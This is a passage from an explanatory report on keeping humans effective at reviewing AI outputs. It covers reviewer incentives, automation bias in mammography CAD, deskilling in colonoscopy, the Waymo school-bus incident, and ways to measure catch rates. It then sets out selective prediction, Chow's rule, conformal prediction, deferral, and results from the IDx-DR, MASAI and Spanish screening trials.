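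Suppose careful checking costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort per case and catches 90% of errors, while approving cases unread takes no effort and catches none. The firm pays the reviewer a reward for every case that turns out right. If the system has a 5% error rate, careful checking raises the chance of a right result by 4.5 percentage points, so the reward must be at least $1/0.045, or about $22, to make the effort worthwhile. The minimum rises to about $111 at an error rate of 1% and about $1,111 at 0.1%. A reviewer who never looks would still collect nearly all of this money, because almost every case is right without checking.

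With these simple rewards, Yin and colleagues show that the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*e*. More elaborate rules, such as a bonus that depends on overall accuracy, might cost less. But under any rule based only on whether the results are right, the required payment still grows without limit as errors disappear. For workers who are indifferent to risk, the minimum payment under such rules grows with the logarithm of 1/*e*. As the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, this minimum rises about 2.3-fold, compared with 50-fold for the simple reward.

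A firm could avoid this result by paying for confirmed corrections instead of right results. At a 1% error rate, the bounty in the example would be $111. A careful reviewer would earn it once in about 111 cases, so the firm would pay about $1 per case. But reviewers' income would depend on luck, and some would start disputing harmless outputs.

The theory also assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, but a radiologist who signs a report also has to think about the patient, their licence and a possible lawsuit. In its summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative claims that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but the theorems don't test it. The Initiative also says that a firm may rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. For example, a system with a 2% error rate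 and a 90% catch rate leaves 0.2% of cases wrong, less than half as many as one with a 1% error rate and a 50% catch rate.

Experiments give the theory partial support. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people without a suitable incentive tended to accept the AI's advice even when their own judgement would have been better. Bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint results, but participants completed fewer tasks, and the bonuses could make them rely less on the AI even when it was clearly superior. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds, on theoretical grounds, that workers choose their effort according to how good they think the AI is, so whether a better model improves the joint result depends partly on how badly they misjudge it.

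### Computer-aided mammography

Breast screening has the longest record of people supervising this kind of software. Computer-aided detection (CAD) places marks called prompts on suspicious areas of a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a radiologist decides what to do. The FDA approved the first CAD product in 1998. Medicare began paying extra for the use of CAD in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists used it on about 74% of American mammograms.

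CAD did less well in ordinary clinics than in the promising early trials. Works in Progress describes an analysis of 430,000 screening mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. In the seven clinics that adopted CAD, doctors did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancers. The analysis was not randomized, but several other large studies had similar results. A review of studies of double reading, in which a second radiologist reads every film, found that the second reader caught more cancers and slightly reduced the number of women called back. CAD did not catch more cancers, and it increased callbacks by 10%. Medicare stopped paying extra for CAD in 2018.

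A laboratory study by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, suggests one reason. Twenty film readers examined 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which contained cancer, along with the CAD output. The team chose cases so that the output was wrong for half of the cancers. Another 19 readers then examined the same films without CAD. According to Works in Progress, the readers with CAD found barely half of the cancers, while those without it found 68%. The difference was greatest for cancers that CAD had failed to mark correctly. Many readers seem to have treated the absence of a prompt as reassurance.

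The study helps estimate how many of CAD's misses people catch, which is what a buyer needs to know. It doesn't measure CAD's overall effect in a clinic, because the software normally misses a smaller share of cancers than it did in the study. The two groups also contained different readers, so differences in skill may explain part of the gap.

A tool can also have no effect on average because it helps in some cases and does harm in others. In another dataset, a standard analysis found that CAD had no net effect on detection. Alberdi's group reanalysed the data and, according to AuntMinnieEurope, found that CAD helped with some combinations of reader and case and did harm with others. The reanalysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a firm should look at results for individual reviewers.

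According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, commercial CAD produced an average of one to two false prompts per case. If five women in a thousand have cancer, a reader has to dismiss 200 to 400 false prompts for each cancer, and may easily dismiss a correct one too.

Psychologists have tested some remedies. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who searched each image before seeing the prompts missed fewer cancers overall than participants who saw the prompts from the start, with no increase in false alarms. But when the prompt was correct, those who searched first missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% for the others, so the better order may depend on how often the software is right. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that a mild warning about the software's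 mistakes had no effect but a stronger one reduced over-reliance, so a standard caution in a user manual probably won't do much.

### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

Catching what a system misses takes the same skill as doing the job without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether doctors keep that skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths, and switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

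The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

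The comparison was not randomised and covered only a few months, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming AI alone (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). A later trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

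| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first and last periods after adjustment for the mix of patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the study measured their unaided work. Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are also unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months, but they may have searched less carefully once they were used to the software. The Norwegian results don't rule out a modest loss, since the interval for experienced doctors runs from 24% lower odds of finding a growth to 12% higher odds.

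The Polish study is closer to a supervisor's situation, because a supervisor uses the system every day. If its result holds, it also affects the evidence for the software. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors in those trials searched less carefully when they worked without AI, part of the apparent benefit came from a worse comparison group. Neither colonoscopy study directly measured how many of the software's misses the doctors caught.

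### When a person and a system do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Two of the experiments show the difference:

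| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The AI made 27 errors per 100 cases in each task. In the bird task, people and the AI together made 17 fewer, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they also changed any correct answers to wrong ones. In the hotel task, people changed four more answers per 100 from right to wrong than from wrong to right. People who are right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question do barely better than chance, so they have little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI. The people judging birds knew things that the AI did not, and could tell when to use that knowledge.

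Combinations of people and software also did better at creating content, such as text or images, than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. A person can keep the useful parts of a draft and rewrite the rest, but usually has to accept or reject a diagnosis as a whole. Performance also depends on how the software directs human attention. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, where the combination found more cancers, the software determined how many radiologists read each scan.

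These averages come from older systems, and from experiments in which mistakes usually had few consequences for the participants. The right comparison also depends on the decision. A hospital that must keep its radiologists should compare a radiologist using AI with a radiologist alone, the comparison that usually favours AI. A firm considering removing its reviewers should compare reviewers using AI with the AI alone. It may still keep a reviewer who lowers average accuracy if that person reliably stops rare disasters.

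### A school bus in Austin

A supervisor can also turn a safe action into a dangerous one. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the American transport accident investigator, states that the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus illegally, with the stop arms still extended, but there was no crash.

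The car had stopped correctly for the bus and drove on because of the agent's answer. Five human drivers at the scene also passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered. A month earlier, Waymo had told regulators that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, after reports of cars passing school buses.

Autonomous vehicle companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo said only that its car can reject a suggestion "if it deems it appropriate". A car can reject advice that conflicts with what it perceives, such as an instruction to drive into an obstacle. In Austin, the car had requested advice because it was unsure what it perceived, so it had less basis for rejecting the answer.

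Markey's office asks whether the agent might have received outdated information because of a connection delay. Waymo reports an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for its overseas staff. Nuro reports 200, and Motional reports 300 from the car to its staff and 80 in the other direction. May Mobility averages 100 to 140, with a worst case of 500, and Zoox's worst case is 333. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says no study or federal standard sets a limit for remote advice.

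A car travelling at that road's speed limit of 35 miles an hour covers 2.3 metres in 150 milliseconds and 7.8 metres in 500. Those distances matter if someone is steering remotely, but much less when the car is stationary and the agent has to recognise a stopped bus. The NTSB gives no delay for this incident and has not determined its cause, but a delay near Waymo's domestic average would be unlikely to explain the wrong answer. An old image, a poor view or a hurried glance would be more plausible explanations.

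A buyer can reduce this risk by requiring more checks on advice that would do more harm if it were wrong. One person's answer may be enough to keep a machine stopped, but advice to leave a safe state could require a second opinion. Getting a second opinion would take more staff time and leave some machines waiting, so it makes sense only when a wrong answer could cause serious harm.

### Measuring the catch rate

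Firms often record how much work passes through human review, but that figure is weak evidence of how many errors reviewers catch. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the amount of code subject to human approval does not show how thorough the review was, what defects escaped it, or whether the reviewer changed any verdict.

The quickest way to measure the catch rate is to plant errors. The firm inserts known mistakes among the system's normal outputs, counts how many the reviewers correct, and removes the missed errors before they do harm. If a firm plants 20 errors among each day's 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 90 of the first 100, the catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%. Planting is especially useful for rare errors. The refund agent leaks bank details once in 10,000 refunds, so waiting for 30 natural leaks would take about 300 days.

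Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make planted errors. A firm can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce mistakes unlike the system's own. It can also reuse real errors that people corrected in the past, which look natural but are known to be catchable. Both methods can therefore overstate the catch rate, and neither includes kinds of error that nobody has found.

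Planted errors can also solve the payment problem. The firm pays reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct, so the incentive stays the same even if the system makes fewer errors. If the effort of checking a case is worth $1 to a reviewer, 2% of cases contain a planted error and careful reviewers catch 90% of them, the bonus has to be about $56 to make checking worthwhile. The bonuses cost the firm about $1 per case, however accurate the system becomes. If reviewers can tell which cases contain planted errors, they will check only those. Frequent planted errors may also make reviewers more alert. If so, the catch rate will fall again when the firm stops planting them.

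Blind second reading measures the catch rate on real errors. A second reviewer handles a sample of cases without seeing the first reviewer's verdict, and an expert settles the disagreements. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 of the system's errors, the second finds 25, and 20 of these are the same. The first reviewer caught 20 of the 25 errors the second found, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. The estimated total is then 30/0.8, or about 37 errors, and both reviewers missed two or three of them. If the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, as they do with faint lung nodules, the true total is higher and the catch rate lower. Hiding the system's output from the second reviewer also helps, because otherwise both reviewers may share an automation bias.

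Second readings are expensive because errors are rare. At an error rate of 1%, a sample needs about 10,000 cases to contain 100 errors. A firm can reserve second readings for the types of case where planted errors would be least realistic, and use the results to check whether the catch rate on planted errors is believable.

Software can easily record overrides, which are cases where a reviewer changes the system's output. Experts should check a sample of them to find out how many replaced a correct output with a wrong one. The records also set an upper limit on the catch rate, because reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of outputs they change. If testing on the firm's own cases put the system's error rate at 5% and reviewers change only 1% of outputs, they are catching at most one error in five.

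## Handing over the cases the system is likely to get wrong

People are bad at finding rare errors among many correct outputs, and checking takes nearly as long when there are none. A firm can avoid much of this work if it knows which cases are risky. In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough, and a person handles the other cases. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles without a person.

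### Error against coverage

To find out what selective prediction would achieve, a firm runs the system on cases with known answers and sorts them by confidence score, highest first. It then calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. Plotting these rates gives the risk–coverage curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) plots one for software that classifies cervical smears and refers the doubtful ones. The confidence score is the probability the software assigns to the class it predicts, which is the usual starting point because classifiers already produce it.

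*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) gives two points on the curve for a model that answered questions on biology and computer security. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Questions | Error at 100% coverage | Error at 60% coverage | Share of errors handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 14.8% | 2.9% | 88% |
| Computer security | 36.6% | 21.1% | 65% |

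Handing over a random 40% of the questions would have removed 40% of the errors, so confidence helped identify likely errors in both sets, but much more so in biology.

A perfect confidence score would rank every right answer above every wrong one. A model with 85% accuracy could then answer the 85% of cases it was most confident about without error and hand over the rest. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real systems fall short of this ideal and divide the shortfall by cause. It can come from ambiguous cases that no score could sort, a model too weak for the task, a score that ranks cases badly, a test set that is too small, or conditions that have changed since training. A better confidence score helps mainly with bad ranking, so a buyer should find out what is causing the shortfall before paying for one.

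### Chow's rule

The curve shows which combinations of error and coverage are available, but choosing one requires deciding how much worse an error is than handing over a case. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the standard way to choose to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters.

Suppose an error costs *L*, a review costs *R*, and the reviewer always gets the case right. If the system has probability *p* of being wrong on a case, letting it act costs *pL* on average, and sending the case to the reviewer costs *R*. The system should therefore act when:

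*pL* < *R*, or *p* < *R*/*L*

If an error costs 1,000 and a review costs 20, the threshold is 2%. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 cases fall below it, with an average error rate of 0.3%, and the other 3,000 average 10%.

| Policy | Reviews | Errors that pass | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Review cases above 2% | 3,000 | 21 | 81,000 |
| Review nothing | 0 | 321 | 321,000 |

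Reviewing only the cases handed over should also make it easier for the reviewer to stay attentive, because one in ten contains an error, compared with about one in 31 among all cases.

The 2% threshold applies to each case, not to the average. If a firm keeps adding cases until their average error rate reaches 2%, the system will act on many cases with a much higher risk of error. In the example, the average error rate among the accepted cases is only 0.3%, but sending more of the remaining 3,000 to the system would lose money.

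*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a similar rule to score tests. With a threshold *τ*, a right answer earns 1 − *τ*, a wrong one loses *τ*, and declining to answer earns nothing. If the chance of being right is *q*, the expected score for answering is *q*(1 − *τ*) − (1 − *q*)*τ* = *q* − *τ*, so answering beats declining only when *q* is above *τ*. At a threshold of 98%, one wrong answer cancels 49 right ones. A buyer can set *τ* to match how serious errors are in its own use and compare systems on that basis, which a plain accuracy score doesn't allow.

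Real reviewers miss errors and spoil some correct outputs. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of errors and spoils a share *f* of correct outputs, the system should act when:

*p* < (*R*/*L* + *f*) / (*c* + *f*)

The firm should leave more cases to the system when its reviewer is less accurate. In the example, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors and spoils no correct outputs raises the threshold from 2% to 2.2%. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and spoils 1% of correct outputs raises it to 5.9%.

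The threshold also depends on the kind of error. For the refund company, a misspelt letter costs $2, so a $20 review is never worthwhile. A leak of bank details costs $20,000, so the same review is worthwhile if the probability of a leak is at least 0.1%. A single confidence score can't distinguish these risks, so the company needs a separate estimate for leaks, or a fixed rule that sends certain refunds to a person.

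### Why ranking matters more than calibration

Suppose a system reports a 3.2% chance of error on each of the 10,000 cases, and 321 of them are wrong. The system is well calibrated, but it has no discrimination, because it gives every case the same score. Every case is above the 2% threshold, so a person still has to review all of them.

Suppose another system ranks the cases well but overstates its chance of error, reporting 20% where the true rate is 2%. The firm can discover this from cases with known answers and set the cutoff at a reported 20%. The system then hands over the right cases, even though its probabilities are wrong.

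Developers often recalibrate a model by stretching or shrinking its confidence scores. If this leaves the cases in the same order, the risk–coverage curve doesn't change. Rabanser and Papernot found that this kind of recalibration does little to close the gap to perfect ranking. To close that gap, a firm needs a score that contains new information about the case, for example from several models trained separately. Checking the ranking as well as the calibration matters in practice, because the Princeton-led study of AI agents found that newer agents were better calibrated but often no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

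Calibration still matters at the cutoff. To apply Chow's rule, a firm needs to know where the true error rate crosses 2%, and it can't find that point without labelled cases. But it can use labelled cases to correct confidence scores that are on the wrong scale much more easily than scores that rank cases in the wrong order.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the cutoff with a statistical guarantee. It produces a set of plausible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For example, an insurer that sorts letters into claims, complaints and cancellations might want that probability to be at least 95%.

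1. The insurer collects 499 letters that the developer did not use for training, and staff label each one correctly.
2. For each letter, it computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the correct label. A high score means that the right answer looked unlikely to the system.
3. It sorts the 499 scores and takes the 475th smallest as the cutoff, because 475 is 95% of 500. Suppose that score is 0.80.
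4. For a new letter, it keeps every label with a score of at most 0.80, which here means a probability of at least 20%.
5. If only one label remains, the system acts. Otherwise a person reads the letter.

If the system gives a letter's possible labels probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%, it keeps only the most likely label and files the letter. If it gives 70% to complaint, 25% to claim and 5% to cancellation, it keeps both complaint and claim, so the letter goes to a person.

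If the new letter comes from the same source as the 499 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 500 places when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has a 475 in 500 chance of being among the lowest 475, in which case the right label is in the set. This holds even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated, but a bad system produces larger sets, so people have to read more letters.

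The guarantee limits the error rate across all letters, but the rate can be higher among those the system files by itself. Out of 1,000 letters, the sets should leave out the right label for at most about 50. If 600 letters get a single label and all 50 failures are among them, the system misfiles 8.3% of the letters it files. The guarantee is also an average over all customers, so the system could do worse on letters in one language and better on the rest.

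To bound the error rate among accepted cases, a firm can fix a confidence cutoff, draw fresh labelled cases and check the ones above the cutoff. If 1,000 accepted cases contain no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 0.3%. If the firm tries many cutoffs on the same cases and keeps the best, the estimated error rate will be too low, so the firm needs new cases for the final check.

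Both methods assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Statisticians call the precise condition exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the cases arrived carries no information. If the insurer launches a new product or a flood brings in thousands of unusual claims, the 95% guarantee no longer holds, and the calculation doesn't show that it has failed. Some versions give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, but they require knowing how the mix has changed. For most firms, the simpler remedy is to label recent cases and recalculate the cutoff regularly.

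### Robots that ask for help

A robot faces a similar choice when an instruction is ambiguous. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person. A language model proposes several next actions and assigns a probability to each, and an extra option covers the possibility that none of them is right. If conformal prediction leaves only one action, the robot carries it out. If it leaves several, the robot asks. For example, if the robot is told to put the bowl in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter, it should ask which one.

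Long tasks need stricter calibration. If the set of actions at each of five independent steps has a 95% chance of including the right one, all five sets do so only 77% of the time. Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole tasks and scored each task by the step with the lowest confidence, so that the guarantee applied to the complete plan. A higher target makes the sets larger and the questions more frequent. A firm can use the formula for machines per operator to check whether it has enough people to answer the questions.

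The guarantee covers only the choice of action, so it doesn't apply if the gripper drops the bowl. It also assumes that the person answers correctly, and the remote agent in the Austin school bus incident answered incorrectly.

### Learning to defer

A confidence score shows where the system is likely to be wrong, but not whether a person would do better. Learning to defer also takes the person's errors into account. The firm collects cases with the right answer, the system's answer and the answer a reviewer gave without help. It then trains a referral rule, often together with the system, to minimise the total cost of the system's errors, the reviewer's errors and the reviews.

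If the system is wrong with probability *p* and the reviewer with probability *h*, handing the case over is worthwhile when:

(*p* − *h*)*L* > *R*

Suppose the system has a 10% chance of error on each of two insurance forms, with the same costs as before. One form is smudged, but an experienced clerk misreads it only 1% of the time. The other has a missing page, so the clerk is wrong 9% of the time. Reviewing the smudged form saves 90 in expected errors and costs 20. Reviewing the incomplete form saves only 10 for the same cost, so it would be better to ask the customer for the page. A rule based on the system's confidence alone would treat the two forms the same way.

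This also explains why adding people helped with birds and hurt with hotel reviews in the experiments on human–AI combinations. The people judging birds were better than the AI on the cases where they overruled it, but those judging reviews mostly were not.

Learning to defer needs many recorded human decisions, including wrong ones, and those records only show how particular people performed under particular conditions. A clerk who used to see a normal mix of forms may perform differently when every form is difficult. If the firm trained the system and the referral rule together, the system may have learned too little about the cases it always hands over to take them back when the expert resigns. A firm with few records is probably better off starting with Chow's rule and measuring the reviewers' error rate on the cases it refers.

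### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier's probabilities add up to 100% across the classes it was trained on. If those classes are only cats and dogs, it must give a photograph of a lorry at least 50% for one of them, and nothing in the training prevents that figure from being 99%. High confidence means that one class fits better than the others, but the input may still be unlike anything in the training data.

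A confidence cutoff can fail after a distribution shift. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* examined answers in which a model had at least 90% confidence. The model was wrong on 3.9% of 848 such answers about biology, 7.5% of 550 about computer security and 38.1% of 21 about scientific papers. The last figure could be from 21% to 59%, but even the low end is more than five times the error rate for biology. A firm that had chosen the cutoff using the biology questions would have badly underestimated the error rates on the others.

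Cutoffs carry over well between samples of the same data. *CropCop* (2026), which describes a classifier of plant diseases, set a cutoff to give 80% coverage on one set of images. On a separate test set from the same benchmark, coverage was within 0.3 percentage points of the target for both versions of the model. This is a useful check on the procedure, but it doesn't show whether the cutoff would give the same coverage on a farm with a different camera.

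Detectors of unfamiliar inputs try to recognise such cases directly. A common method has four steps.

1. Run the training cases through the network and store the list of numbers it computes just before its final decision.
2. Do the same for a new case and measure its distance to nearby stored cases.
3. Choose a distance that only 1% of ordinary cases exceed.
4. Hand over every case beyond that distance.

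At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector sends 100 of every 10,000 ordinary cases to a person unnecessarily. The extra reviews are worthwhile if the detector catches a broken scanner, but hard to justify if unusual cases almost never occur.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report that detectors designed for unfamiliar inputs consistently do worse than plain confidence at separating a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. A classifier can get an odd image right and an ordinary-looking one wrong. Their explanation is that the confidence score already captures much of what a distance measures, namely how clearly a case belongs to one class.

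Shin and Kim's own method supplements confidence with information that confidence leaves out. It removes the 512 main directions of variation from the network's internal numbers and uses the remainder to measure how far a case is from correctly classified training images of the class the network chose. It combines this distance with ordinary confidence, using a weight chosen using normal data. In 382 of 385 combinations of network and changed conditions, the combined score matched or beat confidence alone, and the three exceptions were within random noise.

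The improvements were often small. Across two versions of the same network, the AUC for detecting errors rose by 0.42 percentage points in the version with weaker confidence scores and by 0.08 in the other. Gains were larger on natural changes, such as drawings of familiar objects or photographs from odd angles, than on artificial blur and noise. The method won't fix a bad referral system, but it may be worth adding because it needs no retraining.

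Simple rules are often better when the dangerous conditions are known. A clinic can reject blurred photographs, and a delivery company can keep its robots indoors when it snows. The rules don't depend on the system's confidence, and staff can understand why a case was refused. But the rules only cover conditions that somebody thought of, so a firm should use them alongside a detector.

A shift can also make a referral system fail by producing more doubtful cases than reviewers can handle, even if the system refers them as intended. If unusual conditions push the share of doubtful cases from 30% to 90%, the reviewers in the earlier example get 9,000 cases instead of 3,000. Waymo's cars created this kind of backlog when they sent confirmation requests during the San Francisco power cut.

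### Errors made with confidence

The obvious objection to selective prediction is that the system makes its worst errors with high confidence, so those cases never reach a person. Handing over doubtful cases therefore removes only the easier errors.

Even accurate systems can make errors with high confidence. The plant classifier in *CropCop* made 82 errors with more than 95% confidence and 18 with more than 99%. None was above 99.9%, but a cutoff that high may send too many correct cases to a person, and the next test set could easily contain a more confident error.

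*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports much worse results for two small language models. It considered only answers with at least 95% confidence, 5,537 from one model and 6,965 from the other. Dropping the least certain fifth of these raised accuracy by just 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the measure of uncertainty. The largest gain was from 73.8% to 79.3%, whereas a perfect ranking would have dropped only wrong answers and raised accuracy to 92%. Within this group, the uncertainty scores contained some information about which answers were wrong, but not nearly enough to identify them reliably.

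The test deliberately left out low-confidence answers, where selective prediction helps most. On the biology questions, handing over 40% of cases removed 88% of the errors. The two results are compatible because handing over low-confidence cases can remove most of a system's errors even when confidence is nearly useless for finding the rest. The number of errors left varies so much between systems and tasks that a buyer has to measure it.

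Confident errors also make the savings from Chow's rule look larger than they are. In the earlier example, the system accepted 7,000 cases with an error rate of 0.3%, so 21 errors got through. If the true rate is 1%, 70 errors get through and the total cost is 130,000 instead of 81,000. The reviewers wouldn't notice because they never see these cases. Checking a random 300 accepted cases would cost 6,000, and by the rule of three, finding no errors would put the rate below about 1%. Any firm that uses selective prediction therefore needs to audit some of the accepted cases.

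The objection is strongest for rare disasters. A system could leak bank details in a reply it rated as high-confidence, but do so too rarely for the error to appear in an audit of 300 refunds. A firm should guard against such errors by limiting what the system can do at any confidence level, for example by blocking it from sending bank details to a new address.

### IDx-DR

IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye damage, combines several kinds of referral. Clinics exclude patients outside its operating domain, the software rejects photographs it can't use, and patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist. It acts alone only on negative results, and those patients return for another test after a year. IDx-DR's American authorisation in April 2018 was the first for an autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for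 AI that clears mammograms alone*.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the trial behind that decision, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. IDx-DR detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It produced a result for 96.1% of the patients whose eyes the expert graders could assess.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients with usable photographs, 200 of whom have the disease. At the trial's rates, the software refers 174 of the 200 and misses 26. It also refers 74 healthy patients. The specialist sees 248 people instead of 1,000, and about 3.5% of the 752 people the software doesn't refer have the disease. Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternative, which in many places is no examination at all. The damage usually progresses slowly, and the next test can still catch a missed case.

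Photographs that the software rejects also add to the specialists' workload. If dim rooms or an old camera spoil a fifth of the photographs, a fifth of the patients need a specialist, however accurate the software is on the rest. A clinic should test its own camera and staff before estimating the savings.

### MASAI and the second reader

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI to decide which scans needed both. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The software gave no score for 368 scans, which went through standard double reading.

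Half of the women, chosen at random, had this AI-supported screening, and the other half had standard double reading. The figures on cancers diagnosed between screenings come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
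|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Readings fell by 44%, and radiologists found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. Every scan still had at least one reader, so the saving could hardly have been more than half. The trial counted only readings, so it doesn't show how much time the radiologists saved. They had extra information to look at, including marks on suspicious areas.

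The rate of cancers found between screenings was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result is less clear than the university's headline about fewer missed cancers suggests. The researchers showed, as planned, that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. It presumably found many of the others earlier than the next screening would have, but some might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the number of low-grade growths that had not yet invaded other tissue did not rise. Results from later screening rounds would help to show how many of the additional cancers were simply found earlier.

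The radiologists read each scan before turning on the AI's marks, though they could already see its risk score. They also rejected many of its warnings, recalling only 38.9% of the women even among the riskiest scans, which made up about 1% of the total. ScienceBlog quotes Gommers as saying that the trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show how much the risk scores, the marks and the choice of one or two readers each contributed. It also used one brand of software and one brand of scanner, in a Swedish programme that recalls few women.

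### Normal mammograms with no reader

In a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, AI classified low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that this approach reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% compared with standard double reading and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3.

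The share of women recalled for more tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. Allegretto writes that this met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. According to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, it did not, and a 14.8% relative increase does look like a real drawback. For every 1,000 women, the programme would find one more cancer and recall about seven more women.

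*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective study of 30,724 Norwegian screenings. Using AI to decide which scans radiologists read could have cut their reading by about 70%, but missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. In a programme that finds 60 cancers per 10,000 women, that would mean missing one or two of the 60. Researchers knew about these cancers because radiologists had read the scans. If nobody reads the low-risk scans, doctors can find the missed cancers only when the women develop symptoms or return for the next round of screening.

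On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced European certification for software that can report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads all remaining scans. Vara says it is the world's first breast AI with such a certificate, but The Next Web notes that the company has not named the body that assessed the software.

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the main study that Vara cites, German radiologists read scans with AI support and chose when to use it. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The Next Web points out that the study didn't test what happens when no radiologist reads the scan. The Spanish trial is closer to the new use, but it tested another company's software.

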